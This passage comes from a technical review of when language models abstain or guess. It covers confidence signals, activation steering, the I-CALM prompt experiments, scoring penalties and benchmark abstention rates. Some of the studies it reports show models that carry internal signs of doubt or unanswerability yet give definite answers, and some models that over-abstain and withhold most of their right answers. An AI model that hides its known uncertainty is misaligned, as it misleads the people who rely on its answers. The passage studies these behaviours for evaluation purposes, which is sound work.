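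The Phase 2 prompt included a false warning that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. A model could therefore have skipped because it judged all four options wrong rather than because it doubted its own choice. GPT-4o's 56.6% skip rate was measured under this strong encouragement, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would skip after a neutral request.

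A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, skipped only 4% of the questions under the same prompt, despite having a real option to skip and a strongly worded warning. Of the five models, it behaved most like those in Yang and colleagues' test, but the researchers left it out of their analysis because it abstained so rarely. Their account of confidence and cut-offs is therefore based on models that already skipped fairly often.

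### Changing the internal confidence signal

A correlation between confidence and skipping doesn't prove that one causes the other. So in Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma 3's activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next.

The researchers compared two groups of 25 questions, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. In one group, Gemma gave its best answer a much higher probability than the skip option, and in the other the two probabilities were close. They subtracted the average activations of one group from those of the other to get a direction associated with confidence. They then added or subtracted a small multiple of this direction while Gemma worked on 500 other questions.

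Gemma skipped about 28% of the questions without any push, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. A statistical breakdown attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between the skip option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how often Gemma skipped at a given confidence.

This is good evidence that an internal signal controls the skip rate, but weaker evidence that the signal is confidence in being right. The researchers chose the two groups partly by how much probability Gemma gave to the skip option, so the direction may contain a plain tendency to pick or avoid that option, along with any estimate of correctness. The accuracy figures fit this reading, because the push changed how many questions Gemma skipped far more than it improved the choice of questions. Gemma answered 53.7% of the remaining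 questions correctly when it skipped 7.0%, and 59.2% when it skipped 66.5%.

### Instructed thresholds

In Phase 4, the prompt gave the model an explicit confidence threshold, T. The model had to silently rate its confidence from 0 to 100, answer if the rating was above T, and otherwise output 5 to ask an all-knowing model for advice. The researchers varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

They then estimated, for each level of calibrated confidence, the instructed threshold at which a model was equally likely to skip and to answer. Leaving aside a small adjustment for difficulty in GPT-4o's case, this is

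T50 = shift + scale × confidence

A model that applied the instruction exactly to its calibrated confidence would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1. A negative shift means the model skips more at every level of confidence, and a scale above 1 means it gives its own confidence more weight than the number in the instruction.

| | Scale | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | −52.3 |
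| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | −8.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 |

For GPT-4o at 80% confidence, T50 is −97.6 + 1.80 × 80, or about 46. So when the prompt asked for an answer only above 46% confidence, GPT-4o skipped half of the questions it was 80% confident on. Higher thresholds produced more skips, but each 10-point increase raised the accuracy of the remaining answers by only about 1.1 points. DeepSeek had the scale and shift closest to the ideal, although its change from answering to skipping was the most gradual of the four.

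Gemma's row comes from a different prompt because Gemma skipped too few questions under the wording used for the other models. With that wording, it skipped fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and an average of 34.4% above that. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. Thirteen of them made Gemma skip more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%. For the main experiment, the researchers chose one that made it skip every question at that threshold.

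This is the study's clearest evidence that the wording of the request is responsible for low skip rates. Gemma's training and the questions stayed the same, and the meaning of the instruction barely changed, yet the skip rate went from low to very high. A tester who tried only the original prompt might have concluded that Gemma couldn't apply a threshold. The result shows what Gemma can do with favorable wording, but the researchers selected the new prompt for its high skip rate, so a builder shouldn't expect the same from an untested prompt.

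### Verbal confidence and the choice of questions

Kumaran and colleagues also collected verbal confidence. After Phase 1, they showed each model the question and its own answer again, and asked it to pick one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These labels separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60.

The models' verbal confidence scores predicted which questions they would skip, even after the researchers accounted for calibrated confidence. For GPT-4o, the two scores predicted skips about equally well (pseudo-R² of 0.148 for verbal and 0.153 for calibrated confidence, with the other predictors included), and using both raised the figure to 0.215. But verbal confidence was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55 compared with 0.75 for calibrated confidence. GPT-4o's skips followed the weaker score about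 as closely as the better one, which helps explain why it skipped so many questions for which it had the right answer.

Gemma's activations just before its answer contained information about both confidence scores, along with other information that predicted later skips. The researchers couldn't identify this other information, but it wasn't hidden knowledge of the right answer. A statistical model trained to predict correctness from the activations reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and what it added to the two scores didn't help predict skips. Raising the flag more often would therefore not have made these models good at choosing which questions to answer.

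### Signs of doubt that don't change the answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the lax cut-off inside the model in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model produced its first word, they took its score for the most likely word that begins an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely word that begins an abstention. A positive margin favors answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

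The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control, since the models had information about unanswerability and answered anyway. They traced the margin to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the model. Components in earlier layers pushed toward an answer, and those in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly to reverse the outcome.

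That looks like a lax cut-off, but the rate of unsupported answers hardly changed when the researchers amplified the components that promote abstention, even by a factor of 1,000. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap in models trained to reason at length, whose internal states indicate that a problem has no solution but whose answers don't mention it. Both studies concern questions without an answer. A signal for a missing premise may be easier to find than one for a misremembered date, so the AUROC of 0.81 may not hold for the answerable questions that matter for a skip flag.

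### Why right-or-wrong grading favors a guess

The best-known account of where the cut-off comes from, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), attributes it to grading. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

In their central argument, they set t to 0 in the earlier scoring rule, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Whatever the model believes, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. That answer has an expected score above 0, so skipping is never the best choice.

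Guessing has this advantage no matter how unlikely the guess is to be right. A model that picked dates at random for 1,000 unknown birthdays would get about 3 right and 997 wrong. Under this grading, it would outscore a model that skipped all 1,000.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" may score lower than a helpful answer with errors. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release, so they have a reason to reject a method that lowers scores by replacing guesses with skips.

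The paper also explains why models make errors in the first place. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern the model could learn, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues use the grading argument to explain why later training doesn't turn these wrong answers into skips.

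*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes another pressure toward answering. Developers often train models on people's choices between pairs of responses, and people tend to prefer a confident, fluent response to a hedged one. Training on these preferences could discourage skips even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

The grading argument is a proof about which behavior earns the most points. It explains actual models only if training and selection moved them toward that behavior. It also fits some requests better than others. In Yang and colleagues' test, the models had to answer whether or not they raised the flag, so raising it couldn't have lowered their accuracy score. The incentive can explain the models' flagging only indirectly, if training that seldom rewarded admitting doubt produced a habit that persists even when admitting it carries no penalty.

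In a follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a direct example of the incentive. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice, this time without answer options. They then asked each model whether its two answers agreed, and replaced the answer with "I don't know" if they didn't. For GPT-5, this check lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, but it raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer. The other three models showed the same pattern. The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but a developer who ranked systems by accuracy would have rejected it.

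### The effect of training on abstention

If training is responsible, versions of the same model from different stages should abstain at different rates. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AbstentionBench*. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, for example because a premise is false, a necessary detail is missing or nobody knows the answer. They measured recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained.

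They tested the published checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1. After pretraining, the model imitated example responses, then learned from preferences between responses, and finally earned rewards for answers that a program could check. The first two stages raised recall for most types of question, but not for questions with missing context. The final stage lowered recall.

This pattern supports part of the incentive account. Rewards for checkable answers are a form of right-or-wrong grading, and abstention fell when training added them. Preference training didn't have the harmful effect that *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* would suggest, at least for Tülu 3.

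Training for long reasoning had a larger effect. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention also fell in mathematics and science, where such training usually helps most. When information was removed from mathematics problems, the reasoning models often made it up and solved the problem.

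The researchers also varied the limit on how much text s1.1 could generate before it had to answer, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More reasoning improved its accuracy, but its abstention either stayed the same or got worse. The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning, then gave a definite final answer. Llama models of different sizes abstained at almost the same rate, so greater size alone didn't help.

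AbstentionBench measures abstention on unanswerable questions, using models from 2025 or earlier. Another language model, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, judged whether each response was an abstention. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 ran at its highest reasoning setting and still skipped more than the two models that generated almost no reasoning. Reasoning therefore doesn't always reduce abstention, and the drop in AbstentionBench probably reflects what the models it tested were rewarded for.

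Experiments that change the reward test this more directly. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B full credit for a right answer or an expression of uncertainty, and none for a wrong answer. The paper reports that the model rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for abstaining controls how a model trades accuracy against wrong answers. These results show that a reward can produce abstention, but they don't prove that the lack of one caused the low skip rates of commercial models, whose developers haven't published such a comparison.

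### How often current models decline

The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues reports February 2026 tests of several commercial models. The prompt contained only the question, with no mention of scoring or the option to decline. In a separate run, the model was told that only right answers would earn credit and that it should make its best guess. The table gives percentages of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. For the first four models, the shares of wrong and declined questions are calculated from the paper's rounded scores, so they may be off by a point or two.

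| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when the prompt asks for a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 71 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 50 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 21.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 20.2 |

Three of the four largest models declined 7% of the questions or fewer, but GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% without any encouragement. When the prompt asked for a guess, it declined only 1.5% and its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, so only about 9% of the answers it had withheld would have been right. By the same arithmetic as before, it declined about 73% of the questions it would have got wrong and still answered about 73% of those it would have got right, for a combined score of 0.47. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.25, and about a quarter of the answers it withheld would have been right.

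These scores are much better than GPT-4o's 0.10, but the comparison is unfair to it. In a multiple-choice test, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so even well-placed skips lose many right answers. On open questions, a guess about an unknown fact is almost always wrong.

The spread between the models also shows that right-or-wrong grading, though it discourages skips, does not prevent them. The developers all face much the same public benchmarks, yet their models decline anywhere from 1% to 63% of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gets fewer questions right under ordinary grading than the company's earlier o4-mini, but it also gives far fewer wrong answers, so at least one developer released a model despite its lower score.

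Telling the four largest models that wrong answers would be penalized didn't lead them to use a sensible cut-off for answering. When the prompt stated a penalty equivalent to 3 or 9 points per mistake, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

*AA-Omniscience*, which deducts a point for each wrong answer, covers more models. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the benchmark, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions. In its April 2026 results, a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 17%, so it declined 83% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, but it wasn't among the three with the lowest hallucination rates.

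Gemini 3 Pro was near the other extreme. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, so the model answered about 40% of all questions wrongly (88% of the 46% it did not get right) and declined only 5% to 6%.

The benchmark doesn't record forced answers, so you can't tell from a low hallucination rate how many of the declined questions the model would have got right. Comparisons over time also need care, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed.

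### Tests for a particular system

A builder can tell the explanations apart with a few hundred labelled questions if the system records a forced answer and a flag for each one.

Researchers can check for a usable signal by collecting at least two confidence scores for every forced answer, such as the probability of the chosen option and P(True), and calculating each score's AUROC. If 150 of 500 answers are wrong, a useless score will usually have an AUROC within 0.06 of 0.5. One poor score isn't enough to conclude that the signal is missing. GPT-4o's verbal confidence, with an AUROC of 0.55, would have failed this test, while its calibrated probabilities, at 0.75, would have passed easily.

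Sorting the answers into about ten groups by the better score and calculating the skip rate in each group can show whether the cut-off is too lax. If it is, the skip rate will be near zero in most groups and rise only in the lowest one or two. If the rate is about the same in every group even though the score ranks answers well, the flag does not reflect the information in the score, and a stricter cut-off would only add badly chosen skips.

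A tester can check whether the original request suppresses skips by rerunning the same questions with a prompt that lets the model skip instead of answering. The tester should try several paraphrases of this prompt, since a single wording would have misled a tester of Gemma, and the prompt shouldn't claim that some questions have no right option unless that is true. The next step is to look up the recorded forced answers to the questions the model now skips. If the skip rate rises and those answers are wrong much more often than average, the original request was suppressing a useful flag. If they are wrong only about as often as average, the new wording has made the model skip more without making it better at choosing which questions to skip.

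Training is the hardest cause to isolate, because prompts alone can't reveal it. With an open model, the builder can give the same request to checkpoints from before and after each training stage, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with Tülu 3. With a closed model, the builder has only indirect evidence. If the scores rank answers well but the skip rate stays low under every wording, training is the most likely remaining cause. In that case, setting a threshold on one of those scores will probably work better than continuing to rewrite the prompt.

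## Rewording the request: permission, penalties and stated thresholds

If a model rarely raises its skip flag, a builder will usually try a new prompt first, because that needs no training or access to the model's internals. The new prompt might add one sentence permitting the model to skip, or a scoring rule with principles and examples. Many such changes alter how often the model skips, sometimes by far too much, but they less reliably improve which questions it skips and rarely let the builder set a particular threshold.

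### The I-CALM experiments

Zong and colleagues compared several wordings while developing I-CALM, a prompt that combines permission, payoffs and principles. The model is instructed to either answer a factual question or reply "I don't know". If it skips the question, it must also give its best guess in the same response. These guesses serve as the forced answers.

The main test used the 14,267 questions of PopQA, many of them about obscure facts. GPT-5 mini ran with minimal reasoning. The table compares four arrangements:

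- **Question only.** The prompt doesn't mention skipping.
- **Permission.** The prompt adds "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know.'"
- **Confidence threshold.** The prompt keeps the permission and asks for a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers then release the most confident answers until coverage matches that of the full prompt.
- **Full prompt.** The prompt keeps the permission and the confidence request. It also announces 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", and lists five principles of truthful communication.

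| | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Error capture | Correct-answer retention | Capture plus retention minus one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini** | | | | | |
| Question only | 97% | 46.7% | 5.0% | 99.4% | 0.04 |
| Permission | 29.0% | 78.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.35 |
| Confidence threshold | 56.4% | 67.7% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.48 |
| Full prompt | 56.4% | 64.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.44 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | | | | | |
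| Question only | 99.9% | 55.6% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Permission | 70.4% | 67.5% | 47.0% | 83.6% | 0.31 |
| Confidence threshold | 70.6% | 67.0% | 47.6% | 85.2% | 0.33 |
| Full prompt | 70.6% | 67.8% | 50.1% | 87.9% | 0.38 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | | | |
| Question only | 96.3% | 31.7% | 5.1% | 99.7% | 0.05 |
| Permission | 0.2% | 87.9% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.01 |
| Confidence threshold | 44.7% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 63.9% | 0.28 |
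| Full prompt | 44.7% | 48.5% | 68.5% | 80.5% | 0.49 |

### Permission to say "I don't know"

Adding one sentence that gave permission to skip cut GPT-5 mini's coverage from 97% to 29%. With that permission, Gemini still answered 70% of the questions, while Llama answered only about 30 of the 14,267. A developer who adds permission because a model rarely skips may therefore end up with one that skips too often.

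Llama clearly abstained too much, withholding more than 99% of its right answers. Whether GPT-5 mini did is harder to judge. Per 100 questions, it gave about 23 right answers and 6 wrong ones under the permission prompt, and 36 right and 20 wrong under the full prompt. The extra answers under the full prompt were wrong about as often as right. The permission prompt is therefore better for GPT-5 mini whenever a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, even though the model then withholds more than half of its right answers.

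A model that skips most questions can still get most of its answers wrong. On SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 hard factual questions, permission to skip cut the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered to 15.7%, and 82% of those answers were wrong.

### Announced payoffs

Payoffs give the model a reason to skip and, in principle, a cut-off. Suppose a right answer earns a points, a wrong one loses b and a skip earns c. Answering has the higher expected score when

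pa − (1 − p)b > c, or p > (b + c) / (a + b).

With I-CALM's payoffs of 1, −1 and 0.4, the break-even probability is 1.4 / 2, or 70%. A system therefore needs a selective accuracy above 70% to beat skipping every question, the earlier test that *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) extends to any set of payoffs. All three models failed this test with the full prompt. Their selective accuracies were 64.5%, 67.8% and 48.5%. GPT-5 mini earned 4,823 points in total, but would have earned 5,707 by replying "I don't know" to every question.

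Zong and colleagues also varied the reward for a skip. The table shows coverage with a one-point penalty for a wrong answer. Every prompt in the table includes the permission to skip and the confidence request.

| Reward for a skip | Break-even | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini with principles | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 50% | 84.8% | – | 67.8% | – |
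| 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 58.9% | 62.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 56.4% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 59.1% | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 60.5% | 61.2% | 54.4% |

Mentioning a reward of 0.2 lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage by 16 points. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 should have moved its cut-off from 60% to 90%, but coverage fell by only 4 more points. With the principles included, coverage rose slightly. GPT-4o mini hardly responded to the size of the reward.

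Extreme values, tested on GPT-5 mini without the principles, show the same thing more clearly. Raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 moved the break-even point from 70% to 99.4%, yet coverage stayed at about 69%. A skip reward of 40 points, against 1 for a right answer, makes answering pointless at any confidence level. The model answered less often with this reward, but it still answered about 43% of the questions (calculated in much the same way as before).

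Multiplying all three payoffs by the same number leaves the break-even point unchanged, so it shouldn't affect how often a sensible model answers. Without the principles, GPT-5 mini's coverage stayed almost unchanged, moving by at most 5 points when the researchers multiplied the payoffs by 10, 100 or 1,000. However, a model whose answers didn't depend on the size of any payoff would also pass this test.

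### Asking for a confidence number

The researchers also removed parts of the full prompt one at a time, again with GPT-5 mini on PopQA.

| | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Capture plus retention minus one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 64% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 57% | 0.33 |
| Without the confidence request | 25% | 74% | 0.30 |
| Without principles | 68% | 58% | 0.38 |

Payoffs and principles both made the model skip more, as expected, but the confidence request made it skip much less. Without that request, coverage was close to the 29% that permission alone produced, and the model withheld many more right answers.

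One possible reason is that a model uses the same internal state to state its confidence and to decide whether to answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that verbal confidence predicted whether a model would later answer or abstain substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In Gemma 4, changing the activations along a direction tied to verbal confidence also changed how often the model abstained. A shared state doesn't explain why asking for a confidence should lower the skip rate rather than raise it. Adding a confidence field to the output can change the flag, so a flag tested without that field needs retesting with it.

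### A stated confidence target and its penalty

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question, along with the matching penalty of t / (1 − t) from the earlier scoring rule. Targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 carry penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × the penalty, which is 0.6, 0.2 and −1.0 at the three targets, so the model should give it at 0.5 and 0.75 and withhold it at 0.9. A prompt that asks for 90% confidence but deducts only 1 point is contradictory, because that penalty alone would justify answering at any confidence above 50%.

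*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tested whether models follow such a target. It put 500 short factual questions to 12 checkpoints from four open model families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a rule from the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues, under which the model should abstain below the target and gets t points for abstaining. In half of the conditions, the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average share of questions on which the models abstained.

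| | No target | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the line at t = 0.75 raised abstention by 71 points. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 left abstention almost unchanged when the prompt included the line and lowered it by 5.5 points when it didn't. In eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters, the same increase in the target raised abstention by at most 4.8 points with the line included.

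High abstention under a strict target is therefore weak evidence that a model is applying the target. A better check compares the model's decisions on the same question at different targets. If its confidence in an answer doesn't depend on the target, it should never skip a question at one target and answer it at a higher one. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints did this on 1% to 40% of the questions.

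Other small wording changes also affected abstention more than the target did. At t = 0.75, stating the rule as a points penalty produced 24% abstention, and two paraphrases produced 35% and 10%. A line asking for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%, and a line permitting abstention without stating a target raised it to 55%.

### Principles and worked examples

The five principles in I-CALM are to be truthful, show respect and humility, avoid assumptions without evidence, take responsibility for one's words, and honor reason and clarity. None mentions skipping. Even so, adding them to the payoffs cut Llama's coverage on PopQA from 77.5% to 44.7% and raised its combined score from 0.24 to 0.49. Gemini's coverage fell from 83.9% to 70.6%, and its combined score rose from 0.22 to 0.38. For these two models, the principles improved the combined score more than the reward for skipping did.

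Tests of single principles suggest some caution, because the answers a model releases can improve while its answers overall get worse. With GPT-5 mini, the rule against assumptions without evidence raised selective accuracy the most, from 58.2% to 63.5%, but the share of forced answers that were wrong also rose, from 55.5% to 61.4%.

The paper reports that the full prompt improved the combined score by 28.7% over the confidence threshold at matched coverage. That figure averages a fall of 8% for GPT-5 mini, a rise of 16% for Gemini and a rise of 78% for Llama. Llama did improve, releasing 21.7 right answers per 100 questions with the full prompt, compared with 19.2 with the threshold at the same coverage. Gemini's selective accuracy barely differed, at 67.8% with the full prompt and 67.0% with the threshold, which is within the margin of error. Its combined score rose mostly because the guesses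 it withheld were right less often, about 22% of the time compared with 28%.

Collecting the best guess under the prompt being tested has a weakness. If the prompt makes the model put less effort into its guesses, the model will seem to choose its skips better.

The gain from adding rewards and principles to announced payoffs carried over to other models and questions. The full prompt had the highest combined score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o mini on SimpleQA-Verified, where the principles raised error capture from 35% to 45% but cut correct-answer retention from 83% to 67%.

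There is little evidence on whether worked examples help. In the personal-records test by Yang and colleagues, none of the examples showed a skip, and GPT-5.4 skipped less with them than without. Including some skips is an obvious remedy, but it needs testing. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* tried three prompts on one 7-billion-parameter model at t = 0.75: one with eight examples, one with the "I abstain" line, and one that asked the model to state a confidence before deciding. The best of the three scored about the same as a version of the model trained to abstain, which answered only 1% of the questions at that target.

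### Models that ignore announced penalties

In several studies, models responded much less to a scoring rule than they did in I-CALM. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a rule of 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "ABSTAIN" and a penalty between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard expert questions). At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but abstention hardly changed as the penalty rose. A second prompt telling the models to use their confidence and abstain if it was too low made almost no difference.

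The researchers then applied the correct threshold to each model's verbal confidence themselves. The scores below are HLE averages over penalties of 10 or more, with the score at each penalty divided by one plus that penalty to keep them on a common scale. A model that skipped every question would score 0.

| | Model's own decisions | Threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
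| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.80 | −0.12 |

All ten models improved, so their confidence scores contained information that they had not used when deciding whether to answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can often estimate their uncertainty accurately but fail to act on it. That is only partly right for HLE, where every model still scored below zero after the correction. Inflated confidence was a large part of the problem there, as Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with a calibration error of about 50 points.

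*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found a similar result for 11 commercial and open models on GSM8K, GPQA and medical exam questions (MedQA). With penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for a wrong answer, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions, although they got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time loses an average of 9.1 points per question.

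An earlier study, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), told six models from 2024 the payoffs for answering or refusing multiple-choice questions. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice. The models refused only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions. When the researchers replaced the question with a pure gamble on one of four boxes, with the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time, so they could reason about the payoffs when there was no question to answer.

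Wu and colleagues then split the task into three separate calls: answer the question, estimate the confidence, and decide from the payoffs. With 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, the six models' average score rose from −3.47 to −1.31 on GPQA and from −0.36 to 0.01 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Putting the same three steps in one prompt did not consistently improve scores. When the penalty for a wrong answer was small, separate calls led the models to refuse questions they should have answered. Even the improved GPQA score was well below the zero that a model would get by refusing every question.

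### What could reconcile the findings

In the I-CALM experiments, GPT-5 mini's coverage was the same with a penalty of 100 as with a penalty of 1, and Wang and colleagues and Mohamadi and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. Skip rates did change when the I-CALM prompts added permission to skip, a reward for skipping, a confidence request and principles. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* suggests from the I-CALM results that whether a skip earns a reward matters more than how large the reward is.

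One difference between the experiments is that Wang, Mohamadi, Wu and their colleagues all gave an abstention 0 points, while I-CALM gave it a positive score. The two scoring schemes are equivalent for a model that maximizes its expected score, but GPT-5 mini's skip rate was 16 percentage points higher when the prompt mentioned a positive reward.

The output format also matters, as the "I abstain" line showed. Wang and colleagues' base prompt listed "ABSTAIN" in the scoring rule but then asked for the model's best answer, which discourages abstaining. That can't be the whole explanation, because their second prompt explicitly recommended abstaining and was no more effective.

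The kind of question probably explains some of the rest. PopQA questions test single facts, which a model either recalls or doesn't. GPQA and GSM8K require reasoning that ends in a definite result, which the model may treat as settled. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the models still answered HLE questions, which are extremely hard. Models do skip less on familiar questions, though. On TriviaQA, where most questions are easier, coverage was between 83.5% and 98.1% with the full I-CALM prompt.

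Models also respond very differently to the same wording. With the "I abstain" line and a target of 0.9, Granite 3.3 8B abstained on 39% of the questions and OLMo 2 32B on 98%. Some larger models do respond to the number itself, but they don't follow it closely. The four commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 abstained more as the target rose, and so did GPT-4o and Gemma 3 with the instructed thresholds described earlier.

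GPT-5-mini behaved differently in two studies. It declined 63% of SimpleQA questions in tests by Kalai and colleagues, where the prompt didn't mention skipping. In the I-CALM experiments, it answered every SimpleQA-Verified question when the prompt contained only the question and a requirement to begin the response with "Answer:". That requirement could explain the difference, as could the minimal reasoning setting used in I-CALM.

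A stated target or penalty is therefore one more piece of wording for a builder to test. Changing "75%" to "90%" in the prompt will not reliably make a system stricter.

### Comparing wordings on held-out questions

Trying many prompts and keeping the best one inflates the result. Suppose 20 wordings all have a true selective accuracy of 75%, and each yields 200 answers in a test. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 81% by chance. The bias is smaller, but still present, when all the wordings are tested on the same questions. Zong and colleagues tried eight payoff settings with the principles on GPT-5 mini. I-CALM's main setting, a reward of 0.4 with a penalty of 1, had the lowest selective risk of the eight, so its figures for that model on PopQA may slightly overstate its performance.

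To avoid this, a builder should divide the labelled questions into a development set and a test set before writing any prompts. Questions about the same person or document belong on the same side. The builder should also fix the cost of a mistake in advance, because the best wording depends on it. With the scoring rule used earlier, the average score per question is

share of questions answered correctly − t × coverage.

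For GPT-5 mini on PopQA, the full prompt scores higher than the permission prompt at t = 0.4 (0.14 versus 0.11) but lower at t = 0.75 (−0.06 versus 0.01). A builder who hadn't settled on t before seeing these results could use them to justify either prompt.

The candidate prompts should differ by one element at a time, first permission, then a reward for skipping, then a penalty, and so on. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) varies the penalty and the abstention instruction separately, so a tester won't mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Each candidate prompt needs several paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues used three. If results vary as much between paraphrases of one prompt as between prompts, the builder is choosing a particular sentence and shouldn't expect a paraphrase of it to work.

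The builder should test every candidate wording on the development set inside the full prompt that the system will use, including instructions on length and format, because even a request for brevity can suppress skips. Besides each prompt's best guesses, the builder should collect one forced answer per question from a neutral prompt that doesn't allow skipping. Judging every wording's skips against these neutral-prompt answers shows whether a better combined score comes from better-chosen skips or from worse guesses. The final choice should still rest on the answers the system gives under each wording, because a new wording can change those too.

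The builder then tests only the winning wording and the original request on the test set, and compares them with the scores for answering everything and skipping everything. The builder can resample the test questions a few thousand times to see how much the difference between the two requests varies by chance. If the builder plans to adjust the stated target later, the test should include at least two targets and count the questions the model skips at the lower one but answers at the higher one. Any change to the wording after the builder has seen the test results needs new test questions.

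## Replacing the yes-or-no flag with a confidence score

Each time the builder rewords a skip request, they have to run the model again to measure the new coverage and accuracy. With a confidence score, they can record the answers and scores once, then try any number of thresholds on them.

### One point or a whole curve
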